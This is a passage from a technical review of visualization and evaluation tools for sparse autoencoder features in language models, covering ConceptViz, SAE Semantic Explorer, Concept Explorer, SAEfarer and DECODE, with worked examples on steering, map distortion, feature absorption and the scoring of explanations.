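The matrix can also make a good explanation look bad. Its axes show ranks, so the texts always spread across its full width. If 20 texts were all about plants, with similarities between 0.60 and 0.62, they could still be scattered far from the diagonal. A correct explanation such as "words ending in -ing" could look bad too, because an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, and texts that contain such words can be about anything.

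### Custom text and steering

To test an interpretation, the user can enter new text and see the feature's activation on each token. Clicking a token shows other features that are strongly active there and highlights them on the map.

In the plant example, the user entered text containing "plant", and the activations were again consistent with the feature responding to the word. Li and colleagues conclude that it responds to both the word and its botanical meaning, but the evidence that it responds to the meaning is weaker. A better test would use a sentence about ferns and roses that never contains the word "plant", but they don't describe such a test.

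The last test is steering. ConceptViz adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state $x$ as the model runs:

$$x' = x + s\,d$$

The user chooses several strengths $s$ and compares the outputs side by side. Templeton and colleagues instead fixed the feature at a chosen value rather than adding to it. If a feature's activation is 5, adding 20 brings its contribution to 25, while fixing it at 20 gives 20. The difference matters most for negative strengths, because applying one is not the same as switching the feature off. If a feature is inactive and $s = -20$, the state moves 20 units opposite to the feature's direction, which the feature could never cause by itself.

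The user's prompt was "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". With a positive strength, the continuations were about plants. With a strength of zero, they were still about the garden but named fewer plants, and with a negative strength, they were about the surroundings and feelings. Steering clearly had an effect, but a prompt about a garden already makes plants likely. A prompt about car workers would have shown whether the feature also promotes factories.

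### What steering can confirm

Steering tests whether a feature affects the output, while the explanations that ConceptViz searches come from texts that activate the feature. For many features, the activating texts are unrelated to the effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives features in Gemma 2 two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens the logit lens lists for it. The output score measures how much a large boost to the feature raises the probability of those 20 tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

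They sampled 100 features from each layer. Output scores were typically near zero in the first half of the model and much higher in the last third, where input scores fell to near zero. Few features scored high on both. Li and colleagues' examples use layers 4 and 11, which are both in the first half of Gemma 2 2B.

A feature for "primary" at layer 8 had a high input score (0.82) and almost no effect on the listed tokens. At a high strength, it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Similarly, boosting feature 983 in the garden example could have had the same effect as placing the word "plant" just before the continuation. We would then expect text about plants even if the feature represents only the word.

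The opposite case is a problem for the search. A feature at layer 22 promoted "hair", and steering with it made the model write fluently about a girl's hair. But its input score was 0, meaning that none of its most activating tokens were among the "hair" tokens it promotes. An explanation written from its activating texts might never mention hair, and a search for "hair" would then miss one of the best features for making the model write about hair.

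A failed steering test doesn't refute an explanation, because the feature may only detect something in the input. A successful test is more informative if the prompt is unrelated to the concept and a moderate steering strength is enough. The ConceptViz guide recommends trying several prompts and strengths.

### Two superhero features

In the second example, a user searched for "superhero" and chose layer 11. The matching features were in groups labeled "power", "spiritual" and "individuals". Feature 6610, in the "individuals" group, had the explanation "references to superhero characters and their narratives". It activated strongly on superheroes' names, and steering with it made the model complete "My favorite hero is" with names such as "Dr. Strange".

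The user then clicked on names such as "Superman" and "Batman" to find other features active on them. Three of these were in groups labeled technical, medical and scientific. The user opened one, feature 12945, and found that its strongest examples had no common subject. Another, feature 9638, was close to 6610 on the map and seemed to concern heroic movies. It responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend.

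From this, the user concluded that 6610 represents heroes in general and 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises. The second conclusion is reasonable, and the user chose good counterexamples to reach it. But Li and colleagues report only that 6610 responded to superheroes. To show that it represents heroes in general, the user would also have needed a strong response to Hercules.

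Clicking on "Batman" was also useful because it found features by their activations, so it could turn up relevant ones whose explanations were wrong. Anyone can follow this example in the online demo, but the demo uses stored results, so users have to install ConceptViz on their own computer to search for other concepts.

### What twelve students thought

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then spent another 20 minutes on a subject of their choice, looking for at least one meaningful feature and testing it. Finally, they rated ten statements from 1 to 5 and gave an interview.

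The average ratings ranged from 4.33, for how easy ConceptViz was to learn, to 4.67, for how well it supported the whole analysis and for whether students would use it again. Of the 120 ratings, 116 were 4 or 5 and the other four were 3. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is equivalent to four students each choosing one point more, so it is weak evidence of which parts work best.

In interviews, one student noted that relevant and irrelevant features sometimes overlapped on the map and suggested taking the query into account when computing the layout. The same student found that steering could take several attempts to produce anything useful. Another said that choosing a layer well required knowing what different layers tend to represent.

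These results are decent evidence that people with this background can learn ConceptViz in 20 minutes and like using it, but they don't show that it leads people to the right features. Li and colleagues don't report which features the students chose for "negative emotions", whether the students agreed with each other, or how long they took. The study also had no comparison tool, so we can't tell whether the students would have done as well by typing the same words into Neuronpedia's search box.

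People can prefer the tool that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI. Participants preferred and trusted the advice more when it included a list of recognized ingredients, but they were better at spotting the AI's mistakes when the advice included photos of similar meals.

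Ratings also depend on how researchers present a tool. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of products that worked identically, with one labeled "new". Up to 77 percent preferred the "new" one, and ratings of the "new" search engine were up to 7.1 percent higher. A reduction of that size would lower a 4.5 to about 4.2, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain the students' enthusiasm. Politeness may have added to it, since Li and colleagues introduced and demonstrated ConceptViz to the students themselves. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, found in 450 interviews in Bangalore that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a device they believed the interviewer had developed.

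The study is fairly typical of its field. Khayat, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics*, counted 182 evaluations in 82 conference papers. Only 14 measured how well people performed, while 67 were case studies, which are easier to carry out. Performance is hard to measure partly because exploration often has no agreed right answer.

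The researchers could have scored the task about negative emotions objectively, at least approximately, by running texts with known emotions through the model and measuring how well each student's feature separated the negative ones from the rest. They could then have compared these scores with those of students who used Neuronpedia. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (2022) recommends supplementing questionnaires with objective data such as usage logs, which Li and colleagues had permission to collect.

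### Features the search can't find

As on Neuronpedia, a wrong explanation can hide a feature from the search or bring up one that has little to do with the query. The user can find the second kind of mistake with the matrix, custom text and steering, but won't test a feature that never appeared. Only the search by activation offers some protection against missing a feature this way, and it requires the user to start with a token on which they already expect a relevant feature to be active.

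Wrong explanations seem to be common. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts each judge the explanations of about a hundred features, then used a classifier to extend each expert's judgments to the rest of a set of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B. Depending on the expert, 45 to 51 percent of the features were labeled as well explained. This estimate is rough because the classifier made many mistakes. Kim and colleagues consider ConceptViz effective for someone with a concept in mind but unsuited to finding failures no one has thought to look for.

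Some explanations are wrong in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined units that seemed to represent a token's first letter. The SAEs had learned something closer to "the letter near the start", but the difference didn't show up in tests on held-out tokens. A user who searched for "words that start with L" would find such a unit and probably see nothing wrong with it.

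Researchers can also find features without using explanations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a method that compares each feature's average activation on texts with some property to its average on texts without it. If a feature averages 4 on texts about superheroes and 0.1 on other texts, it is a strong candidate, whatever its label. But the user has to collect suitable texts and choose the comparison carefully. If all the superhero texts are film reviews and the others are not, features for film reviews will score well too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring features aren't always the most effective for steering, so the candidates still need testing.

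### Up to a million features

Li and colleagues built their examples with 16,384 features per layer, but searching and drawing the map remained fast in tests with up to one million features. The main computational burden for larger collections is the UMAP layout, which is computed before anyone opens the tool. Li and colleagues suggest spreading that computation over several machines.

The tests measured speed, and no one has tested whether people can still navigate a map that large. If the software kept the same three levels of detail, each of the 90 smallest groups would grow from about 180 features at the current size to about 11,000 on a map of a million. Feature splitting would add to the work, because a search for "San Francisco" in Anthropic's largest dictionary might return eleven features with similar explanations, and the user would have to test each one to learn how they differ.

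## SAE Semantic Explorer and Concept Explorer: two kinds of feature map

ConceptViz maps every feature in a layer, so its maps get more crowded as the number of features grows. SAE Semantic Explorer, which Yan and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, reduces the crowding by leaving out most of the features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) introduces Concept Explorer, which keeps every feature but starts with a small sample that users can expand.

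### Features that match a list

Yan and colleagues don't show every feature because there are too many to take in, and many are of low quality or respond to several unrelated things, so a complete map may not mean much. Their users start with a list of concepts instead. The main list, THINGSplus, was compiled by people and has 1,448 concepts, such as panda and breadsticks, in 53 categories, such as mammals and food. The other list, compiled by a language model, has 1,683 topics from eight academic disciplines.

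The features come from Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 at each of its 26 layers, or 1.7 million in all. For each concept, the tool searches the features' explanations on Neuronpedia and keeps features whose explanations have a similarity to the concept above 0.5, a threshold users can change. A bar chart shows how many concepts were found at each layer. Clicking a bar opens a UMAP map of that layer's matching features, with a ball mapper graph beside it. Users can also pin a category such as food and see which other categories share features with it.

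The list keeps the map readable, but the map leaves out any concept not on the list. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the quality of the explanations.

### A ball mapper graph by hand

UMAP can separate similar features or put unrelated ones together, and the second display is there to reveal such errors. It uses a method from Dłotko (2019), in *Ball mapper*, which summarizes a cloud of points as a graph without flattening it first:

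1. Take the first point that no ball covers yet and place a ball of a fixed radius around it.
2. Repeat until the balls cover every point.
3. Draw each ball as a node, and link two nodes if their balls share a point.

Suppose the points are 0, 1, 2 and 5 on a line and the radius is 1.2. The first ball, around 0, covers 0 and 1. The next uncovered point is 2, and its ball covers 1 and 2. The last ball covers only 5. The graph has three nodes, one for each ball, and the first two are linked because both balls contain the point 1.

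A different radius or starting point can change the graph:

| Radius | First point | Nodes | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | {0, 1}, {1, 2}, {5} | first two nodes |
| 1.2 | 1 | {0, 1, 2}, {5} | none |
| 3.2 | 0 | {0, 1, 2}, {2, 5} | both nodes |
| 0.9 | 0 | {0}, {1}, {2}, {5} | none |

For this reason, *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) recommends computing the graph for several radii and several orders of the points.

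Unlike a UMAP map, the graph guarantees that two points in the same node are at most two radii apart, and that two points in linked nodes are at most four radii apart. But close points can end up in unlinked nodes. For example, taking the points 0, 1, 2.6 and 1.5 in that order with a radius of 1.2 gives the nodes {0, 1} and {1.5, 2.6} with no link, although 1 and 1.5 are the closest pair. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that two features are unrelated.

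The guarantee is also weaker for features, because SAE Semantic Explorer uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. With a radius of 0.3, two features in the same ball can each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the feature at its center. If they lie on opposite sides of that feature, their cosine similarity with each other is $2 \cdot 0.7^2 - 1 = -0.02$, so they are almost perpendicular.

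By default, the tool estimates a radius from the distances between features, then reduces it by 10 percent at a time until no node has more than five features. Small nodes are easier to read, but the limit can break up a dense group. In the second row of the table, a limit of two points per node would shrink the radius from 1.2 to 0.97 and put points 0, 1 and 2 in separate nodes with no links.

### From layer to layer

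For the THINGSplus concepts, the UMAP maps showed dense clusters in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers and a more connected arrangement in the later layers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model starts with general representations, refines them into specialized concepts and then combines those concepts. The ball mapper graphs showed many small groups in the middle layers, rather than the two large clusters in the UMAP maps.

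The small groups could partly come from the limit of five features per node, and the paper doesn't report whether they persist with other settings. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) similarly warns that loops in ball mapper graphs mainly reflect how the balls cover the data. The features that match the list also differ between layers, so the maps do not follow the same features through the model.

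The result for food and electronic devices is more convincing. In both displays, features for the two categories were mixed together at layer 0, while each category formed clearer groups at layer 25. Features were assigned to categories by their explanations but positioned by their vectors, so the separation is some evidence that the vectors reflect the difference in meaning.

The academic topics changed less from layer to layer, perhaps because they are more abstract. In one graph, Yan and colleagues followed a path between mathematics and computer science and took it as a sign of how the model relates the two fields. But any two nodes in a connected graph have a path between them, so the path is informative only if the topics along it come in a sensible order.

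The best example of the two displays working together involves three features related to music albums. The UMAP map separated two that were nearest neighbors in the original space, but the ball mapper graph put all three in one node. A list of each feature's true nearest neighbors would also have revealed the mistake. Yan and colleagues do not count how often UMAP separates such pairs, so we can't tell how much users would miss without the graph.

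### HUMAP: landmarks and random walks

Concept Explorer avoids crowding by dividing the map into levels. It uses HUMAP (Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues, 2021), a hierarchical version of UMAP. The bottom level contains every point, and each higher level a smaller set of representative points called landmarks.

To choose landmarks, the software links each point to its nearest neighbors, with stronger links to closer ones, and starts random walks along the links. At each step, a walk moves from point $i$ to its neighbor $j$ with probability

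$$T_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_k p_{ik}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. Marcílio-Jr and colleagues found that ten walks of ten steps from each point worked well. The points where the most walks end become the landmarks, and the user decides how many to keep.

Suppose there are four points, A, B, C and D, and B is the only neighbor of the other three. B's link to A has a strength of 1, and its links to C and D have a strength of 0.5 each. A one-step walk from B therefore goes to A half the time and to C and D a quarter of the time each. If four one-step walks start from each point, on average 12 end at B, two at A, and one each at C and D, so B becomes the landmark because it is the best connected.

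To measure distances between landmarks, the software starts more random walks from the other points, and each landmark collects the points whose walks reach it. Landmarks that share many points are close together. If the largest collection has 40 points and two landmarks share 10, their similarity is $10/40 = 0.25$ and their distance is 0.75. The software then arranges the landmarks as UMAP would, and repeats the whole process to produce the next level.

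Each point on a lower level belongs to the region of influence of one landmark. When the user selects landmarks, the software draws a new map of only the points in their regions. In a test on a neural network's representations of 70,000 clothing images, the top level had a cluster of bags, which the next level separated into those with visible handles and those without.

The landmarks keep nearly the same positions from one level to the next so that users do not lose their place. Marcílio-Jr and colleagues found that keeping these positions stable made the full map less accurate by one measure of structure. They considered the loss of accuracy worthwhile but left user experiments for later.

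### 36,864 features from SmolLM2

Marcílio-Jr and Eler tried Concept Explorer on the 36,864 features of an SAE for one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini wrote an explanation for each feature from the 16 texts that activated it most strongly. An embedding model turned the explanations into vectors, and HUMAP arranged them on a map, where each circle's area shows the size of a landmark's region. A side panel shows the selected feature's explanation and example texts, and users can label or merge groups.

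The tool is meant to help people find the main concepts, the rarest ones and the relationships between them. In an area about punctuation, where many features respond to the ends of sentences, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found one that specializes in dashes and list markers. When they opened a landmark elsewhere, with 20 features in its region, the new map separated programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators.

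Rare concepts are harder to find than this example suggests. No walk can end at a feature that is not among any other feature's nearest neighbors, so such a feature can't become a landmark, and users see it only if they open the right region. A small region of influence, which the tool treats as a sign of rarity, means only that few other explanations resemble the feature's explanation, and the feature itself could still be active on every page of text.

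Marcílio-Jr and Eler describe the design as suitable for millions of features but don't demonstrate this. Their case study uses fewer than 37,000 features, and the largest datasets in the HUMAP paper have 70,000 points. Neither they nor Yan and colleagues report a user study, so there is no evidence about which design helps people more.

### How flat maps distort distances

SAE features are often almost equally far apart, because most of their directions are almost perpendicular. A flat map can't preserve these distances, since at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from each other, compared with four in three-dimensional space. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which examines models trained on the gene activity of single cells, reports an average cosine of 0.0007 between features. When UMAP projected these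 features onto a plane, they formed a cloud with no structure.

A map can also show clear structure where there is hardly any. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that adding the same amount to every squared distance between points leaves the possible t-SNE maps unchanged. They also took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances very slightly and got strikingly different maps.

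Their proof covers t-SNE, but UMAP's formula for the strength of a link has a similar weakness:

$$p = e^{-(d - \rho)/\sigma}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to a neighbor, $\rho$ is the distance to the nearest neighbor, and $\sigma$ adjusts for how crowded the area is. Suppose a feature's nearest neighbor is at distance 1 and a second neighbor is at distance 3, so $d - \rho$ for the second is 2. If we add 100 to every distance, the two neighbors are at 101 and 103, and $d - \rho$ is still 2. The links are the same, so UMAP would produce the same map, even though the second neighbor was three times as far away as the first and is now only 2 percent farther. A wide gap on the map therefore does not show that two groups are very different.

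Even keeping neighbors together is hard. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) examines graphs that record which points are neighbors. For the vast majority of these graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbors close and other points apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Real data may be easier to map than a typical graph, but we can't assume that two dimensions are enough.

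Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* and concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbors, clusters and outliers. PCA and multidimensional scaling (which tries to preserve all distances) are better for comparing distances or densities and for judging how far apart labeled classes are. In 136 papers on visual analytics, researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP for these comparisons and judgments too, and 44 percent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

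By this standard, readers can reasonably use SAE Semantic Explorer's UMAP maps to look for clusters, but not to judge how well food is separated from electronic devices. It therefore matters that the ball mapper graph agrees with the maps on that separation.

The evidence on outliers is less clear. This matters for Concept Explorer, which treats isolated points as possible rare concepts. Jeon and colleagues cite a user study in which people found outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their tests distant outliers often appeared inside clusters. An isolated point on such a map is worth inspecting, but a rare feature may also appear inside a cluster.

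Biologists have had a similar dispute about whether to use overview maps at all. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so much that the maps do more harm than good when used for exploration. They recommended targeted analyses that start from a hypothesis, as Yan and colleagues do for features. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that Chari and Pachter had measured the maps' quality inadequately. Lause and colleagues agreed that the maps do not preserve distances, but they used measures of neighborhoods and cell classes to show that the maps contain useful biological information.

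The reply is a good argument for using a map to find a group worth examining, but not for drawing conclusions from the space between groups. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package for inspecting distortion on the map itself. Neither feature explorer has such a display, although the ball mapper graph reveals some of the same distortion.

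### Vectors or explanations

A map that preserves every distance can also mislead if it measures distances between the wrong things. SAE Semantic Explorer uses explanations to choose features but places them by their vectors, while Concept Explorer, like ConceptViz, places features by their explanations. Because HUMAP's input consists of explanations, Concept Explorer's map shows which explanations resemble each other, although Marcílio-Jr and Eler write that HUMAP shows the structure of the model's activations. The model may arrange the features differently.

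In their own case study, for example, the texts they gave GPT-5 mini used double angle brackets to mark the token on which the feature was active. The prompt explained this, but GPT-5 mini often described the brackets as if they were part of the original text. An appendix lists 21 features in a group called "Markers", and at least 16 of their explanations are about double angle brackets. According to one explanation, the feature responds to any word in such brackets. Another describes bracketed periods in web addresses as a way to disguise the addresses, but that feature more likely responds to periods in web addresses.

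These features probably have little in common except the mistake in their explanations, but they form a neat group on the map, so a user could easily take them for related concepts in the model. The user could spot the mistake by reading the example texts, but only if they knew how the prompt had marked those texts.

A map of explanations may also be least reliable for the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the features that accounted for the most total activation tended to be harder to interpret. These features were also more redundant, meaning that other features had nearly the same directions. A map of vectors should place these near-duplicates together, but a map of explanations could separate them if their explanations differed.

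Explanations can also leave out how much of the preceding text a feature depends on. "References to uncertainty" could describe a feature that responds to one word or one that responds to a whole paragraph, so a map of explanations could put both kinds side by side. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measured this dependence for features in Gemma 2 2B. The measure is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. For six features at layer 12, the ten nearest neighbors by direction tended to have similar values.

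The two kinds of map could also give the same feature different neighbors. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox" in SAE Semantic Explorer, they kept finding features related to Fox News, and the nearest neighbor was a feature for wolves. A map of explanations would probably have put Fox News near other broadcasters. But the wolf feature may be the nearest only among the features that matched THINGSplus, a list of things such as animals and food. Features for other news channels might not have matched the list, which would leave them off the map.

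Maps of vectors also have limits. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features with similar directions add similar things to the hidden state, but they may be active on different tokens and have no effect on each other. When nearly all the directions are perpendicular, as in the models of gene activity, a map of vectors may show no groups. The study of those models also mapped the features by their biological annotations, but any groups on such a map reflect similarities between the annotations.

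## SAEfarer and DECODE: deciding which features to inspect and trust

A map shows which features are similar but not which are worth inspecting, and neither SAE Semantic Explorer nor Concept Explorer marks features whose explanations are wrong. To help users choose, SAEfarer ranks features by how a text classifier behaves when they are active, and DECODE sorts them by whether their explanations are sound and, if not, whether the problem lies in the explanation or the feature.

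### Ranking features by a classifier's mistakes

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed list, so anyone with a labeled dataset can count its mistakes. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) use those counts to rank features. Their tool runs in a Jupyter notebook, a common programming environment for data analysis. Capital One, the bank where two of the three work, says on its *SAEfarer* page that the tool began in 2025 as an open-source prototype.

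Their main example is a version of BERT that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They trained an SAE on its hidden states with 6,144 features, exactly eight of which are active on each token. An article activates a feature if the feature is active on at least one of its tokens. For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix from the articles that activate it, which counts how often the classifier gave each label to articles of each true class.

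Suppose a feature is active in 40 articles:

| True label | Predicted World | Predicted Sports | Predicted Business | Predicted Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sports** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Business** | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| **Sci/Tech** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and SAEfarer ranks the features by the share of articles with that combination. For articles predicted as Business that are really Sci/Tech, this feature scores 8/40, or 20 percent. The user can also choose "Any" for every label, or "Different" for every label except the other one selected. To find features associated with a Business prediction, right or wrong, the user sets the true label to "Any", which gives this feature 24/40, or 60 percent. Setting it to "Different" counts only the incorrect Business predictions, here 9/40. Choosing "Any" as the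 predicted label and "Different" as the true label counts all the mistakes, here 10/40.

These are shares of all 40 articles. The classifier mislabeled 8 of the 19 Sci/Tech articles as Business, or 42 percent, but none of the rankings uses that figure. A feature active in 95 Business articles and five Sci/Tech articles would score only 5 percent for this mistake, even if the classifier mislabeled all five as Business. Rare features can score misleadingly high. If a feature is active in two articles and the classifier gets one wrong, its error rate is 50 percent. The table of ranked features shows how often each one is active, so users can discount such cases.

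Clicking on a feature opens a page with example texts, the confusion matrix and a box for testing new text. A heatmap shows the average probability of each label at different activation strengths. For a feature that responds to sports statistics, the average probability of the Sports label was high at every strength.

SAEfarer's rankings don't account for how strongly a feature activates. One feature activated most strongly on mentions of the space shuttle, and more weakly on words such as "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. An article with that word counts as much in the ranking as an article about a shuttle launch. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest giving strong activations more weight, and they acknowledge that the rankings show only correlation. If the classifier often mistakes articles about technology companies for business news, a feature for company names will rank high whether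 or not it contributes to the mistake. Switching off the feature and rerunning the classifier would test whether it does, but SAEfarer can't do that.

### What five PhD students wanted

Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five PhD students who worked on interpretable machine learning and already knew about SAEs. After a tutorial and some practice questions, each student spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. They gave SAEfarer an average score of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which is rated "good". The exploration was open-ended, so the study does not show whether the students found the features most relevant to the classifier's mistakes.

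The students generally found the rankings clear and helpful, but they often wanted to read the whole article rather than an excerpt of a few words around the most active token. Sometimes the classifier's prediction disagreed with the dataset's label but looked reasonable from the excerpt, and the students could not tell which was wrong. Features were also harder to test, because a student who copied an excerpt into the test box could get different activations without the rest of the article.

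Most of them also wanted to see all the features active on one text, and some wanted to examine groups of features that tend to be active together. This makes sense for a classifier, because a mistake may depend on a combination of features that each look harmless alone.

Some of the students doubted the SAEs. One called SAEfarer a nice tool but said "it will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues plan to experiment with the SAE's size and sparsity and to ignore padding, the filler tokens added to make all inputs the same length.

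### Feature or explanation?

When an explanation doesn't fit a feature, the explanation may be wrong or the feature may have no clear meaning. A better prompt could fix a wrong explanation, but fixing an unclear feature would require a new SAE.

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two automatically with four scores. Clarity measures whether new texts, written by a language model to fit the explanation, activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. If $p$ is the chance that a fitting text activates the feature more than an ordinary one, the score is $|2p - 1|$, so $p = 0.5$ gives 0 and $p = 0.9$ gives 0.8. Responsiveness makes the same comparison with existing texts that a language model has judged to fit or not. Purity measures whether the texts with the strongest activations all fit, and faithfulness measures whether steering with the feature produces more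 text that fits.

One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". New texts about belts hardly activated it, so clarity was low. Purity was high because the texts that did activate it contained the word "belt". This pattern suggests a good feature with a vague explanation. If clarity is high and purity is low, the feature probably also responds to other things.

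Using several scores matters because one can improve while another gets worse. Puri and colleagues examined Transluce's explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. These explanations had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the full set, and their purity was lower.

In all of this, language models judge the work of language models. DECODE, which Kim and colleagues built, puts people back into the process. Its users assign every feature to one of five categories in three stages:

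| Category | Stage | At fault | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 1 | SAE | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary |
| Well explained | 2 or 3 | Neither | The explanations match the texts that activate the feature |
| Missed syntax | 3 | Explanation | The texts share a surface pattern, such as a word ending, that the explanations omit |
| Missed context | 3 | Explanation | The texts share a topic or tone that the explanations omit |
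| Noisy activation | 3 | SAE | The texts have no common pattern |

The first stage is for comparing pairs of features, the second for judging whether each remaining feature's explanations are adequate, and the third for investigating the cause when they are not. In the third stage, users can also decide that an explanation was right after all.

### "Sta" and "state"

In the first stage, one pair an expert examined was features 13143 and 13256 of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13143 was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Feature 13256 was active only on "state". Each looked fine by itself, and the explanation "references to 'state'" was accurate. But feature 13143 seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", so the expert labeled the pair as incoherent splitting.

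A likely cause is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced to the way SAEs are trained. Suppose a model represents "begins with *sta*" as $(1, 0)$ and what is specific to the word "state" as $(0, 1)$, so the vector for "state" is $(1, 1)$. An SAE with one feature for each property needs both features to reconstruct that vector. If the second feature's direction is $(1, 1)$ instead, that feature alone can reconstruct the vector. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training penalizes the number of active features, so it favors the second solution, in which the "sta" feature stays inactive on "state".

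Chanin and colleagues found such a gap in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 at layer 3 seemed to respond to words that begin with "s", but it was inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to the word "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "begins with *s*" direction as feature 6510's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much along that direction as feature 6510 does when active. Switching off feature 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the "begins with *s*" part from its direction, switching it off had little effect.

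They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. Some splitting is harmless, though. In one SAE, words beginning with a capital "L" and a small "l" had separate features, and each followed a clear rule.

Kim and colleagues did not run such experiments on the "sta" pair, so absorption remains a guess there. DECODE may also miss many similar pairs, because by default it automatically passes any feature whose direction has a cosine similarity below 0.40 with every other feature's. In Chanin and colleagues' example, the similarity between the "short" feature and the "begins with *s*" direction was 0.12. If the "short" feature's similarity to feature 6510 was also that low, DECODE would have passed the pair before anyone saw it.

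### Three explainers and three scores

In the second stage, the user reads 20 texts that activate a feature, five from each quartile of activation strength. DECODE also shows three explanations of the feature, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among the three models as a sign of reliability, as qualitative researchers often do when several people code the same interviews.

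The software splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If a model writes $p$ phrases, each has a weight of $1/p$, so a wordy model doesn't count for more. A group with phrases from $m$ of the three models gets the score

$$S_k = \frac{m - 1}{2} \times (\text{total weight of the phrases in the group})$$

and the feature's agreement score is the sum over all groups, divided by 3. It is 1 if all three models agree on everything and 0 if no two agree on anything.

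The explanations for feature 12133 of the same SAE disagree. Neuronpedia lists three, only one of them by a model that DECODE uses. GPT-4o mini wrote that the feature responds to terms from medical studies, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it responds to programming commands, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it responds to terms from scientific and programming documentation. If we treat each explanation as one phrase and group the last two, that group scores $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$. The medical explanation scores 0, so the agreement score is $1/3$.

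Low agreement does not always mean that a feature is confusing. Llama wrote its explanations from the 20 texts, while the other two sets came from Neuronpedia, where the models had received different input. And models can agree because they share a bias, so DECODE also tests each explanation with three scores from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*:

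- **Detection** gives a language model the explanation and several texts, and asks which of them activate the feature. The score is the share of correct answers.
- **Fuzz** uses texts that do activate the feature, with some tokens marked. In some texts the marks are on the active tokens, and in others they are on random ones. The model has to say which texts have the right marks.
- **Embedding** asks no questions. It turns the explanation and the texts into vectors and measures how often a text that activates the feature is closer to the explanation than one that doesn't. If two activating texts have similarities of 0.7 and 0.4, and two others have 0.5 and 0.2, the activating text is closer in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75.

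Guessing gives about 0.5 on all three scores. They cost much less than simulation scoring because they don't require predicting an activation for every token. Detection and fuzz cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

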